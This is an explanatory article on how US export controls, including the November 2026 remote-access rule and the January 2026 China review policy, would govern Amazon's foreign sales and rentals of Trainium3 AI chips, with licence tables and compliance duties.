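Amazon couldn't avoid the threshold by dividing Trainium3 into smaller chips, because the strictest category also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 400 square millimetres of silicon would have a density of 10. Export Compliance Daily describes a second category, 3A090.b, which covers many chips that are slower or less dense.

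Shipping the chips directly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan wouldn't avoid American export law either, because it also covers foreign-made chips produced with certain American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, confirms that this provision still applies to advanced chips worldwide.

### Which buyers need a licence

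The answer depends on where the system is going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is based.

| Buyer of a Trainium3 system | Does Amazon need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A German or Japanese company | Not normally |
| A local company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes |
| An American company's data centre in one of those five countries | No, if the seller files the required reports |
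| A company in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| A company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Yes, and the Bureau will usually refuse |
| A company from one of those places with a data centre elsewhere | Yes, and the Bureau will usually refuse |

The Bureau added the five countries in November because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Diversion means that a buyer passes chips on to someone who could not have got a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials.

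The November rule restored licence requirements for older groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster, and Saudi Arabia is in one of those groups. Amazon would therefore need a licence to sell Trainium racks to Humain, the company AWS is working with in Riyadh. The exemption for American companies covers only the five newly added countries, so AWS probably also needs a licence to install its own chips in Riyadh.

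### Could Amazon sell Trainium3 in China?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the Bureau would refuse every advanced chip for China and Macau. Since January 15, the Bureau has considered chips below two performance limits case by case. Judged only on performance, Trainium3 could qualify for this case-by-case review.

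| Chip | Calculated TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 limits | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| Trainium3 | About 20,100 | 4,900 | Yes |
| Trainium4 (2026 targets) | About 100,700 | 24,500 | No |
| Nvidia GB200 | About 40,000 | 8,000 | No |

Trainium3 is only 4% below the TPP limit, so a slightly faster version would fail.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The chip had to be commercially available in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. AWS had been renting out Trainium3 for six weeks by then, but Amazon had not sold any of the chips, and it is unclear whether renting counts.

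The seller also can't ship more to China and Macau than half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If chips in AWS's own data centres don't count as shipped to customers, Amazon's total is zero, so it couldn't yet ship any to China. To sell 10,000 chips there, it would first have to sell 20,000 to customers for use in the United States.

Amazon would also have to certify that the exports wouldn't delay any orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for their chips. That would be difficult while Trainium3 is scarce. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, so the chips would have to travel from Taiwan to China through the United States.

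Sales to China aren't impossible, but these conditions give Amazon little reason to pursue them.

### Why renting and selling differ in law

For years, a foreign company that couldn't buy an advanced American chip could often rent access to one through the cloud. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to an opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. The Bureau decided that providing computing power this way, with the chip staying where it is, was not an export.

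The November rule narrows that gap. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.)

The rule works mainly by controlling the hardware that goes into a data centre. A seller needs a licence if it knows that an overseas data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. "Large" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. Each Trainium3 chip has a TPP of 20,136, so 596 chips would exceed the limit. Four full UltraServers, with 576 chips, would be just below it, and a fifth would exceed it. If Trainium4 meets its targets, 120 chips would exceed the limit.

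The rule adds up the computing from data centres linked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

The law treats AWS and foreign buyers differently in some countries. AWS has data centres in all five of the newly added countries. It can send Trainium3 racks to its own site in Singapore by filing reports, and rent the chips to a Singaporean company. To sell that company the same racks, Amazon has to apply for a licence. The company might instead accept an AI Factory, which AWS would run in the company's building. That might qualify for the exemption if AWS counted as the recipient, but the Bureau might decide that the company was the real user.

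Renting also lets AWS respond faster if a customer in Malaysia turns out to be working for a Chinese company that can't get a licence. AWS can close a renter's account the same day, but racks that Amazon has sold will keep running even if it stops sending parts and updates.

The November rule largely does not apply to chips that AWS rents out from Virginia, because the hardware never leaves the United States. AWS must still obey other laws, including sanctions on particular customers.

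### What Amazon would have to check

The Bureau expects chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. For example, Amazon would need a licence to sell to a data centre company registered in Germany if that company belonged to a Luxembourg holding company owned by a group in Shanghai.

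Amazon also can't protect itself by not asking questions. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely. If a small company with no obvious customers ordered 50 UltraServers for a site in Malaysia, Amazon would have reason to ask who would use them.

These duties continue after delivery. If the buyer later provides Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount of computing, the buyer or whoever operates the data centre must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing this when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027. Amazon will probably want contracts that require buyers to report such customers and get permission before reselling a rack.

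The Bureau's summary of the November rule doesn't include a requirement to track each chip's location. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required exported AI chips to include location verification. If Congress adopted such a requirement, Amazon would need to build this feature into its systems before shipping them, and some foreign buyers would dislike owning a machine that reports its location to an American company.

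### How much control a foreign owner would have

A foreign company that owned a Trainium system would still need American permission for some things owners usually do freely, such as certain resales. Selling the racks to a company in another country would count as a new export, known as a re-export, and even a sale within the same country could need a licence.

A replacement server contains four Trainium3 chips, so it falls under the same rules as the original system. If each chip fails once in 50 years on average, and each failure disables the whole server, an UltraServer without replacements would lose about 12 of its 36 servers in five years. A buyer could reduce this risk by ordering spares with the system under the same licence.

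Updates may also need a licence, because the requirements cover software and technology related to the chips. AWS's decision to publish most of Trainium's source code should help, since American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download.

Foreign governments seem unlikely to shield buyers from these rules. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, says data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore was reviewing the details of the November rule with American officials, and that a government spokesperson said the country did not condone companies that used their links with it to break other countries' laws.

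Nvidia's advanced chips and Google's TPUs are subject to the same American export controls, so the rules don't put Amazon at a particular disadvantage. But a government that fears losing access to American technology in a political dispute would gain less by buying Trainium than it might expect.

### What could change before late 2027

The rules have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

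The Bureau will take comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the 12 million TPP limit and on how the Bureau adds up linked data centres, both of which matter to Trainium buyers. If the current limit were halved, three full UltraServers serving Chinese companies would be enough to require a licence. The firm also thinks some of the Bureau's statements about whether earlier data centre projects were legal could be challenged, so lawyers may argue over past rentals as well as future ones.

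Another change could come even sooner. In September 2025 the Bureau extended its restrictions on listed companies, which it considers security risks, to certain businesses they own. It then suspended the change, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. If the change takes effect, Amazon will have to check whether a listed company owns enough of an unlisted buyer for the restrictions to apply.

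A company planning a data centre for 2028 can't know which of these rules will apply when its Trainium racks are ready to ship. Before paying a deposit, it will want to know whether Amazon will return the money if the Bureau refuses a licence.
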